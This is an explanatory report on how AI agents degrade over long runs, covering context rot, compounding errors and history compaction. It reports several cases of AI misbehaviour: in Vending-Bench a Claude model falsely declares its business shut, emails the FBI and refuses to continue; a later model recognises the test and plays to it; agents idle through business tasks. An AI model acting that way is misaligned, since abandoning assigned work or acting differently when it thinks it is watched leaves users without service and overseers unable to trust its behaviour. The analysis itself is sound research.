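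Starting over also helped. Xia and colleagues ran eight independent attempts at each question, discarded those that ended in doubt and took a majority vote among the rest. Discarding the doubtful attempts raised Qwen3.5's average from 64.9% to 69.4%. With the same number of tool calls, the best context remedy did better on the two benchmarks where agents often gave up, but plain repeated attempts matched or beat it on the third.

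### Proposed causes

The most common explanation is that attention spreads too thin. Because attention weights sum to one, every additional token takes a share. Suppose the passage the model needs has a score 10 higher than that of every other token. Its weight is then

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n)

where n is the number of other tokens. That comes to 96% with a thousand of them, 18% with 100,000 and 2% with a million. The arithmetic is right, but the remedy is cheaper than it looks. To keep the same weight in a context ten times longer, the score needs to rise by only ln 10, or 2.3, and a model could learn to make its scores sharper.

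*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested whether length alone lowers accuracy. The model had to recall a code from a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", surrounded by neutral filler. One model with 1.5 billion parameters stayed at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler was sentences of the same form, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

This is weaker evidence that distractors are to blame than it looks, because many of the filler sentences gave a different code for the same river, and nothing marked one code as the right one. With one rival code, even a perfect reader would be right only half the time. In the shorter contexts, where some trials had no rival code, the models were right at least 97% of the time despite the similar sentences. Chroma's near misses are better evidence against distractors, because the question in that test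 has one correct answer. Liu found that irrelevant text did almost no harm, though only for small models, short contexts and simple recall.

Reasoning may be more sensitive to length, but experiments that hide filler from the model can't show what ordinary length does. In 2025, Du and colleagues hid the filler from the model's attention but kept the gap in position where it would have been, and accuracy still fell. Liu repeated this with general-knowledge questions and found losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 hidden tokens. But in the recall test, hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. The gap itself seems to disrupt the model, perhaps because such gaps never occur in training.

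The remaining possibility is that models have seen too few long examples in training. This is plausible because developers train on very long sequences for only part of the time, as DeepSeek did with V4.1-Flash. None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on different amounts of long text, which would be the proper test. The best indirect evidence is how quickly models have improved. GPT-5.2 scored 47 points more than GPT-5.1 on MRCR at the same input length, which suggests that its developer changed how the model uses its context, whether through training or design.

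Some of the decline in long runs probably comes from the number of dependent steps rather than from context rot. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models chains of dependent operations, such as updates to a set of account balances. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% when the model had its full history, and by half when Mittal shortened the history. The models were mostly old or small and the chains had at most 32 steps, so the result is weak evidence about a nearly full window. But *ProgramDistill* (2026) also found that, among coding-agent runs with similar context lengths, success fell as the number of interdependent repairs rose.

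Mittal's result seems to contradict Xia and colleagues, who found that shorter contexts help. The results probably differ because of what the history contains. A search agent's old results are mostly dead ends that it can safely discard, whereas every step in a chain of account updates affects the final balance. A debugging job has both kinds of history, and it is often hard to know in advance which parts can be discarded.

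### Whether context rot is a passing defect

In retrieval, context rot doesn't look like a fixed property of long inputs. MRCR scores have risen too far and too fast for that, and GPT-6 Astra's score drops by less than four points between 256,000 and a million tokens.

The case is weaker for agent work. GPT-5.2 scored 85.6% on MRCR at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, but its success rate on LOCA-bench fell by almost half between the 8K and 128K sizes. The comparison is rough because OpenAI ran MRCR at maximum reasoning effort and LOCA-bench used medium. Still, a model that retrieved well did much worse at the larger size on tasks where it had to decide for itself what to look for and when to stop. Astra's 96.3% therefore doesn't settle how well it would do on those tasks.

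These agent studies are also old for the field. Zeng and colleagues tested models from 2025, and Xia and colleagues left out closed models because companies usually encrypt those models' reasoning. Newer models may well do much better. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks. One window can't hold that many tokens, so the claim is about runs that span several windows, connected by notes or summaries.

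Developers will most likely train away much of the premature stopping, as they did the retrieval errors, because both are visible failures that training can penalise. Even when models use the window better, long chains of dependent steps will still be difficult, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

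## How long reasoning goes off course

After a few hours of work, much of the text in an agent's context window consists of its own plans, guesses, commands, and interpretations of results. The model draws on this text much as it draws on the user's instructions, and a guess from three hours ago can look just like a finding. Suppose an agent is looking for the cause of a slow web page. At step 40 it checks one table and writes that the database is fine. That sentence stays in its input for the next thousand steps, so the agent keeps looking elsewhere, although it never checked the other tables.

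A false belief is a wrong statement in the context that the model keeps acting on, and it can spoil a long run even when nothing outside the run goes wrong. The agent can also repeat an old move, such as a repair that failed two hours earlier. It can drift from its goal, so that a request for a faster page ends in a rewrite of the test suite. It can contradict an earlier decision, for example by storing times in one time zone at step 100 and reading them in another at step 600. Or it can stop too early and report the first plausible cause with most of its budget unused. One run often shows several of these failures, because a false belief tends to lead to the others.

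### The tea in Pokémon

In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro lost many hours because of a single false belief while playing the 1990s Game Boy game Pokémon Blue, according to *Gemini 2.5*, Google's technical report on the model (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025). Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, built the harness it used to play.

At one point in Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player gives him water, soda or lemonade from a vending machine. In the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard instead wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. Gemini had evidently learned about both versions in training and mixed them up. Several times it concluded that it needed the Tea, and it spent hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

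The harness partly explains why such a mistake could last so long. Every 100 turns it replaced the record of Gemini's actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. Gemini also kept a list of goals in the window. A wrong goal could therefore end up in the list and both levels of summary, and remain there long after the harness had deleted the turn that produced it. Comanici and colleagues call this context poisoning, where misinformation sits in so many parts of the context that it can take a very long time to undo.

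As a safeguard, Zhang had a second instance of Gemini read the same context every 25 turns and try to point out hallucinations. Yet Comanici and colleagues name both this critic and the goal list among the sources of the fixations. That makes sense if the critic relied on the same poisoned text for its information about the game. Some of the resulting plans were absurd. Gemini proposed to walk into a house and out again in the hope that a guard would move. At other times it let all its Pokémon faint, because the game then carries the player to the nearest Pokémon Center, at the cost of half the player's money.

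For a second run, Zhang told Gemini to act as a complete newcomer and disregard its prior knowledge of the game. It then avoided several of the earlier hallucinations, but it may also have lost information that would have helped in a few critical places.

Gemini's stubbornness was sometimes useful. After losing to the gym leader Misty, it spent more than 24 hours training two Pokémon for the rematch, won, and went on to finish the game. Within the run, hunting for the Tea must have looked much like training for Misty, since both were sensible-sounding subgoals with slow progress. But the game displayed each level the Pokémon gained, whereas a failed search showed only that Gemini hadn't found the Tea yet, and nothing in the game could show that the Tea did not exist.

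Once its context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini also tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, though Comanici and colleagues call this observation anecdotal. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, calls this behavior context distraction, in which a model relies on a long context and neglects what it learned in training. The Tea error was close to the reverse, because it came from training and the context preserved it.

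### Compounding errors and the rate of repair

A common argument holds that long runs are bound to fail. Suppose each step is right with a probability of 99.9%, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the run. The chance that n steps all succeed is then

0.999ⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of finishing without a mistake is 90% for 100 steps, 37% for 1,000 and 0.005% for 10,000. Raising reliability to 99.99% only increases the number of steps it can complete with a 37% chance of success from 1,000 to 10,000. By this argument, any fixed error rate limits how long an agent can usefully work.

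The reply is that agents can notice mistakes and fix them. Say a run is either on track or off track. At each step an on-track run goes off with probability e = 0.001, and an off-track run gets back on with probability r = 0.05. The share of time on track settles at

r / (r + e) = 0.05 / 0.051 ≈ 98%

The agent makes about one error per 1,000 steps, and each error now lasts 20 steps on average, so the agent is off track for about 20 of every 1,000 steps. Only 37% of runs get through 1,000 steps without an error, but 98% are on track at the end.

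Everything depends on whether errors are permanent. With the error rate fixed at one in a thousand, the chance of being on track changes with the repair rate as follows:

| Chance of repair per step | On track after 1,000 steps | On track after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 57% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% | 91% |
| 5% | 98% | 98% |

Some errors are harder to notice than others, so the chance of being on track doesn't level off as it would if every error had the same constant chance of repair. A broken program produces an error message, while a wrong assumption about what the customer wanted may produce nothing. If the agent repairs nine errors in ten at the 5% rate and never notices the tenth, it is on track 89% of the time after 1,000 steps but only 37% of the time after 10,000. Repairing nine errors in ten therefore lets it run only about ten times longer before it goes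 off course. Noticing an error doesn't help much if the agent has already sent the email or deleted the file. The chance of repair may also fall as an error ages, if each new summary repeats it.

METR's data offer some support for the idea that agents repair their mistakes. GPT-5's time horizon is a little over two hours. If errors piled up at a constant rate per hour and were never repaired, its chance of completing a ten-hour task would be only about 5%, but METR's fitted curve puts it at nearly 25%. However, the curve pools tasks of very different difficulty, which would flatten it even if no run ever recovered from a mistake. Watching what agents do after a mistake gives better evidence.

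### Vending machines and the FBI

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, tested how well models could run a simulated vending machine business. Each model got $500 and a machine that cost $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order by email, tell a subagent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each of these jobs is easy. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and used about 25 million tokens, mostly because the model reread the last 30,000 tokens of its history at each step. It could also keep notes in a scratchpad and two databases. Each model had five runs.

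Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, with an average final net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for one person who played for five hours. But one of Sonnet's five runs didn't sell a single item, and every model had runs that failed.

The runs usually failed in the same way. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed that the goods had arrived. If they were coming later in the day, the subagent found nothing to stock and reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead decided that the system had failed and announced that it was closing the business. When it noticed that it was still being charged the $2 fee, it wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. For the rest of the run it refused to continue, saying that the business no longer existed. Each step followed from the one before, since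 a fee charged to a closed business would be suspicious. Another Sonnet run blamed poor sales on the machine's location and began looking into permits for a new spot, but sales were poor because it had not stocked the machine.

o3-mini's worst run began with the same mistake about a delivery. Later the model started describing its tool calls in ordinary prose, which the harness couldn't execute, and kept doing so for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. If the model had a 5% chance of correcting an error at each step, the error would last more than 100 steps only 0.6% of the time. The chance of correction in these runs must have been far lower.

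Recovery can depend on the model rechecking evidence it already has. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and spent hundreds of messages on laments and stories about itself. Around message 1,081, it reread a delivery email that had been in its inbox for some time and realised that the date was later than its attempt to stock the machine. It then restocked and made sales again.

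Backlund and Petersson also asked whether full memories caused the breakdowns. For each of nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the 30,000-token memory filled up. The correlation was only 0.167, and Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory was full. They concluded that a growing input couldn't be the whole explanation.

The conclusion is probably right, but the correlation is weak evidence for it because it depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. Three Gemini models stopped selling within a week of filling their memories, and a full memory may have contributed, perhaps because the harness was starting to drop older messages. The traces are better evidence, since they show runs collapsing over a misread delivery date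 that was visible in the model's context. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger memories did worse than agents with smaller ones, which fits with context rot but not with a shortage of space.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

If errors accumulate faster than a model repairs them, several runs at the same problem should end up in different places. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and several other institutions, measured this. They ran a model on the same question at least 30 times and split its error in two:

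error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how widely single answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. On a question with four options where A is right, a model that always picks B has an incoherence of zero, because its errors are perfectly consistent. A model that picks A in 40% of runs and each of the others in 20% has, in squared-error terms, a bias² of 0.48 and a variance of 0.72, so its incoherence is 60%. Error-incoherence measures disagreement between runs, so it doesn't directly show whether one run stays consistent with its own goal and earlier decisions.

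The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors were more scattered on questions that took more reasoning. Because harder questions take more reasoning, Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. Errors in the longer half were again clearly more scattered, though accuracy was about the same.

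The models chose their own reasoning lengths in that comparison, and a model may reason longer because it is already unsure, so the result doesn't prove that long reasoning leads models off course. Hägele and colleagues also raised the reasoning budget directly, which is a better test of the effect of length. Accuracy rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that larger budgets improve backtracking and error correction, though the companies don't publish how the budgets work.

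A more drastic fix is to average the answers of separate runs. With o4-mini, averaging E runs reduced the variance in proportion to 1/E and left the bias unchanged. This is possible for exam questions because every run can start from the same place, but an agent that has already emailed a supplier can't undo the email and try again.

In a toy experiment, small transformers were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Their paths became more scattered with every step. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than how to stay on the path. The task is far from real agent work, but it isolates the accumulation of errors with a target that is known exactly.

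### Where larger token budgets stop helping

A direct way to find out how long thinking stays productive is to give models far more tokens than usual. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute gave three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, including Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, the harness summarised it. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but a second model ended the attempt after three or more equivalent answers in a row. In half of the attempts, the harness reported whether each answer was right.

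The tests were SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations). The budgets grew by very different factors, so the last column shows the gains on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Extended budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold budget |
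|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

HealthBench flattens out almost at once, and SWE-Bench Pro is nearly flat by 30 million tokens. Terminal-Bench looks flat only because the extended budget was just over a third larger than the usual one, and all six models were still improving when it ran out. All ten models tested on a set of hacking exercises were also still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is based on 12 problems and is very uncertain, but Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while the later models generally kept improving.

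These budgets include all the text the model rereads at each turn, so 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro amounts to about 250 turns. A plateau at 30 million tokens therefore comes after some hundreds of turns, not weeks of work.

How the attempts ended is better evidence about repair than the curves are. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 69% of attempts reached a correct answer, 31% ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. In that 31%, the model had feedback that its answer was wrong but didn't find a better one before the rule on repeated answers stopped it. A fourth or fifth attempt might have succeeded, so part of the plateau may come from that rule.

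Feedback still helped when models had other ideas to try. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model resubmit added 25 points if it was told whether its answer was right, and 9 points if it wasn't. The gap was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, at 16 points versus 13, perhaps because a programmer can run tests and so has less need of an outside verdict.

The curves also don't show when a model finds a correct answer and later abandons it, because they count an attempt as solved from its first correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues checked the attempts without feedback by scoring only the first or the last answer, and scores dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached good answers and then moved away from them. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct answer kept it.

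### Agents that work for days

Agents in late 2026 rarely collapse the way Sonnet did. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and adds suppliers who cheat, deliveries that fail and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of $15,515 over five runs, with a spread of about $1,100, which is too small for any of the runs to have collapsed. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which earned less than the older Opus 5 ($11,182). According to Epoch AI's summary page *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The best model earns about a quarter of that, so the main obstacle is now running the business well rather than staying coherent for a year.

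Work on real software has changed in a similar way. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says that earlier models stayed on task for a few minutes, "maybe an hour". When they investigated a fault, they named the first plausible cause and stopped. An earlier Claude Opus finished one database migration but left a series of subtle bugs. Claude Fable 5 worked for eight hours overnight and was still making progress in the morning. Before a similar migration, it wrote down the rules the result had to satisfy and then kept to them.

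This is one engineer's impression, published as a customer testimonial on the seller's website. But writing rules down first is a plausible reason for part of the improvement. Stated rules give the agent something to check each change against, so it can catch bugs that might otherwise go unnoticed for hundreds of steps. In the two-state model, this raises r. Training for persistence probably accounts for much of the rest.

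Models still stop too early. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven leading models that each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make money. Almost all chose to sleep for most of that time, one of them for more than 40 hours straight, and none earned anything. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a similar test from December, three newer models ran 15 real businesses for 77 hours, and all 15 lost money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Three days is too short to expect a profit from most new businesses, so the losses themselves mean little. But a model that can work for days still needs a reason to keep going when feedback is slow.

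False beliefs have also become harder to spot. Claude Fable 5.2 finished only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognised the test and recalled the paper about it. For the whole simulated year it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It was right that this was a test and that some suppliers would cheat, but it drew the wrong conclusions from that. Every bad delivery seemed to confirm its suspicion, so it had little reason to change course.

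## Replacing the history with a summary

When an agent's history no longer fits in the context window, the harness usually replaces it with a shorter summary, and the agent continues from there. This is called compaction. Most popular coding agents do it, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and it lets one line of work run far past a million tokens. It also prolonged Gemini's false belief about the Tea for hours, because the summaries included that belief.

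### How compaction works

Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) documents the procedure in Pi, an open-source coding agent:

1. **Trigger.** After each turn, Pi compares the size of the history with the context window. It starts compaction when the history gets close to the limit, or at once if a request fails for being too long.
2. **Summary request.** Pi sets aside the latest 20,000 tokens, roughly 5 to 20 turns, and sends everything older to a model in a separate request. The request asks for a structured summary with sections for the goal, the progress so far and the key decisions.
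3. **Rebuilt context.** Pi assembles a new context from the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the summary and the recent turns, which it keeps word for word.
4. **Continuation.** The agent carries on from there until the history reaches the limit again.

A 900,000-token history might shrink this way to 20,000 tokens of recent turns plus a summary of a few thousand tokens. Other harnesses do this differently. Claude Code, for example, adds the five files the agent opened most recently, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*.

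At the next compaction, the model summarises its current context, which already contains the previous summary. Harnesses usually keep the full history on disk and could write each summary from that instead, but this would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates that condensing a history of 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for each new summary.

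The timing of compaction is also a compromise. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that if a harness waits until the window is nearly full, the model works with stale and mistaken text for many steps. Compacting at fixed intervals can interrupt the agent in the middle of a subtask and erase information it still needs.

### Deleting instead of summarising

The simplest alternative is truncation, in which the harness deletes the oldest messages until the rest fit. This takes almost no compute and can't add a false statement, but it removes messages regardless of their content. The user's original request is usually among the oldest, so the harness has to protect it separately.

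Truncation works well when the state of the work is stored somewhere else. In 2026 the company Tufa Labs won first place in a contest run by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. Its agent constantly dropped its oldest messages while it played puzzle games, but it kept the game as variables in a running Python program, so it could look up most of what it needed.

Clearing tool results is more selective. The harness swaps each old result for a short placeholder and keeps the record of the tool call and everything the model wrote. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide from Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that reads eight review articles of about 41,000 tokens each. Once it has taken notes on an article, it rarely needs the full text again, and if it does, it can reopen the file. Clearing is riskier for results that the agent can't get back, such as the log of a crash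 that happens once a week.

*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) presents a system that deletes parts of the context according to how pieces of work depend on one another. The agent divides its work into episodes. An exploratory episode gathers information, such as by reading code, and ends with a short description of what the agent learned. An action episode changes something, and the agent has to name the explorations it relied on. When the context passes 80,000 tokens, a program that doesn't use a model strips the oldest finished action episode, on the assumption that its effects are already in the files. The program strips an exploration only after removing every action that relied on it, and it never deletes the user's messages.

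GPT-5.4 worked through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a single session this way, processing more than 80 million tokens. It averaged 68.25% over five runs, compared with 68.40% when each task got a fresh session. So what remains from earlier tasks doesn't have to make an agent worse at later ones. But the tasks are independent, so an agent that forgot everything between them would have done just as well.

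A smaller experiment did require memory. GPT-5.4 had to add a function to the Linux kernel, make its output available through a system file, build the kernel and test both changes in an emulator. With ordinary compaction, the summary after the first task described what the new function did but omitted the data structures and helper functions that the second task needed, so the agent had to search the code again. With structured eviction, the agent still had them, though it later got stuck in a loop while configuring the emulator and needed a person's help. Across this and two other projects, eviction cost 23% less than compaction.

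Deleting actions first works better for building software than for debugging it. When the agent tries a repair and then undoes it, no trace of it remains in the files. If the agent labelled the repair as an action, the program would delete the record early, and the lesson would survive only if the agent mentioned it in a later exploration.

### What a lossless summary would have to preserve

A summary doesn't need to preserve the whole history to be lossless for the task. It has to preserve everything that future decisions depend on. Let H be the history, S the summary, and x whatever the agent comes across afterwards, such as a test result or a new request. The summary loses nothing that matters if, for every x that could occur,

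best action given S and x = best action given H and x

Summarizing is difficult because the model writes S before it knows x. Tirmazi and colleagues treat this as a communication problem between two people. One knows the history and sends a single message of limited length, and the other receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone. They prove that the shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that does so.

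Suppose an agent has inspected some of a project's 1,000 files and may later need to know whether it inspected any given one. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of inspected files. If two different sets led to the same summary, the agent would be wrong in one of the two cases about any file that is in only one of the sets. A summary that is always right therefore needs at least 1,000 bits. If the agent knew in advance which file would matter, it would need only one bit.

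Real summaries fall well short of this limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only ask whether a given item was in the set. The answers were close to random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure that stores a set approximately, did much better at the same size. Few real histories look like a list of 15,000 arbitrary items, so this is weak evidence about ordinary work. But it shows that a model may write a poor summary even when it has been told what kind of question to expect.

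### A failed repair without its reason

Suppose an agent is investigating a website that times out under load. The application shares 20 database connections among all its requests. The agent suspects this is too few and raises the number to 100. The application then crashes on startup, because the database accepts at most 50 connections. The agent undoes the change and moves on, and soon afterwards the harness compacts the history.

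Two hours later the agent discovers that each request holds a connection for 9 seconds. With 4 requests arriving every second, the site needs 4 × 9 = 36 connections at once. The right repair is to allow about 40. Whether the agent finds it depends on one line of the summary:

| Line in the summary | Likely next step |
|---|---|
| Nothing about connections | Raises the number to 100 again, and the application crashes again |
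| "Tried more database connections, didn't help" | Rules out the connections and looks elsewhere |
| "Raised connections from 20 to 100, but the database refuses more than 50; undone" | Sets the number to 40 |

The last line is perhaps fifteen tokens longer than the middle one. But at the time of the compaction, the limit of 50 was a detail of an abandoned idea, and a model trying to be brief could reasonably have left it out. The middle line does the most damage, because "didn't help" is true but suggests that connections aren't the problem, and nothing prompts the agent to check. If the summary left the repair out entirely, the agent would crash once more, but the crash would reveal the limit again.

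Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, found both kinds of failure in 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway, had a model condense the history to a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from the summary. The agent then solved 56.7% of the tasks on average across 12 summarizing models, and 68.5% with the best of them, Claude Opus 5. Among the failed runs, repeating finished work was 18 percentage points more common when the summary omitted something critical. Summaries that presented a guess as settled were more common in runs that ended early (57%) than in runs that used up their budget (46%).

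The test is harsher than normal use. The coding histories averaged under 9,000 tokens, which Pi would have kept word for word, and the summaries were only a few hundred tokens long. Each agent also got only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so repeating a single search could make it fail.

The loss from compaction depends on where the progress is stored. In web research, success fell from 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through the run to 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through, since the evidence existed only in the history. In coding, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% for the same change in timing. Agents that continued a coding task from the three-quarter point with no summary still solved 71.9%, because the half-finished program contained most of the progress. The program can't contain the rejected alternatives, which Chen and colleagues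 name among the main things a coding summary needs to include.

*T1* (2026), a report on training an agent for command-line work, describes a period when a configuration error made 98.3% of attempts at a full summary fail, and the harness kept only a short fragment of the history. The agents repeated completed work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

### Losses over repeated compactions

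A single compaction is the best case, because each later one works from what the earlier ones left. Codex shows users a warning that several compactions can make the model less accurate.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured this loss over as many as 30 consecutive compactions in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. On ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from a working copy without seeing its source code. The first message sets three rules: the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. The rules appear nowhere else, so after a compaction the agent knows them only if the summary repeats them. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, although the harness had explicitly asked the model to keep constraints.

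If every compaction dropped each remaining rule at the rate of the first, almost no rules would be left after ten compactions, but about one was. This is probably because the average mixes models that drop few rules with models that drop many. A typical summary by Claude Opus 4.6 was missing 0.51 rules, and one by GPT-5.3-Codex was missing 2.73.

This barely affected scores on the tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference, and GPT-5.4's scores held up even after 16 or more compactions. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, when the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens, and about 0.60 when it compacted at 260,000 or later. Salle and colleagues attribute the general stability to the design of the benchmarks, in which the goal never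 changes and the work is on disk, so an agent can recover most of what it lost by reading its own files.

Summarizing is riskier when the agent works with a person, because instructions arrive throughout and often exist only in the conversation. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of the users' instructions. They lost only 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The agent can tell from a half-built feature that the user wanted it, but nothing in the files shows that the user asked it not to touch the payment code.

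None of the four other methods that Salle and colleagues tried beat the default summary, including one that saved the full history to a searchable file. Some did worse, but the estimates are rough because they come from two runs per task on a handful of tasks. When the harness deleted the model's reasoning before asking for the summary, GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not get worse. Developers can also train models to write better summaries, although *RECAP* (2026) notes that the effect of any one summary depends on many later actions.

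### Two ways to remember a game

The clearest evidence of how much it matters how a model's history is handled comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple two-dimensional puzzle games from ARC Prize. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so a model that keeps relearning the rules scores badly.

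In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, had an official score of only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to interpret the game again at every step. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages.

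OpenAI built a harness that kept the model's private reasoning in the history from one action to the next, a setting called retained reasoning, and used compaction instead of truncation. The score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. The model thought less before each action and followed more consistent strategies. In one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, it solved all six levels.

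OpenAI gives a single score for the two changes together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from each. It also measured the new limit in tokens instead of characters, though it says this made little difference because the game grids use about one token per character. Testing each change alone would help, but it wouldn't fully separate their effects. Retained reasoning makes the history grow faster, so the agent reaches the limit sooner and depends more on how the limit is handled. A summary can also only record insights that are still in the history when the model writes it. Compaction therefore helps more when the reasoning is retained, as GPT-5.4's drop on PaperBench also suggests.

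ARC Prize ran the comparison itself for GPT-6 Astra, on games it doesn't publish. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's tools for managing context, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks.

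| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

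The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 percentage points. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter was 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

Astra took careful notes, using a compact shorthand it invented for positions, rules and plans, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". But it had to keep rewriting this summary, guessing each time what it would need, while the Provider Adapter kept the earlier thinking until it no longer fit in the context window.

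The bottom row is the most puzzling. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to retain, yet the Provider Adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Unless Astra reasons privately even at that setting, much of the gain must come from the rest of the history and how the harness condenses it. This may not hold for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used a different harness in July.

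ARC Prize has changed its position on which test is fair. It launched the benchmark in March 2026 with a deliberately bare harness, to measure the model rather than the ingenuity of people who build software around it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test that supports this concern, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handcrafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

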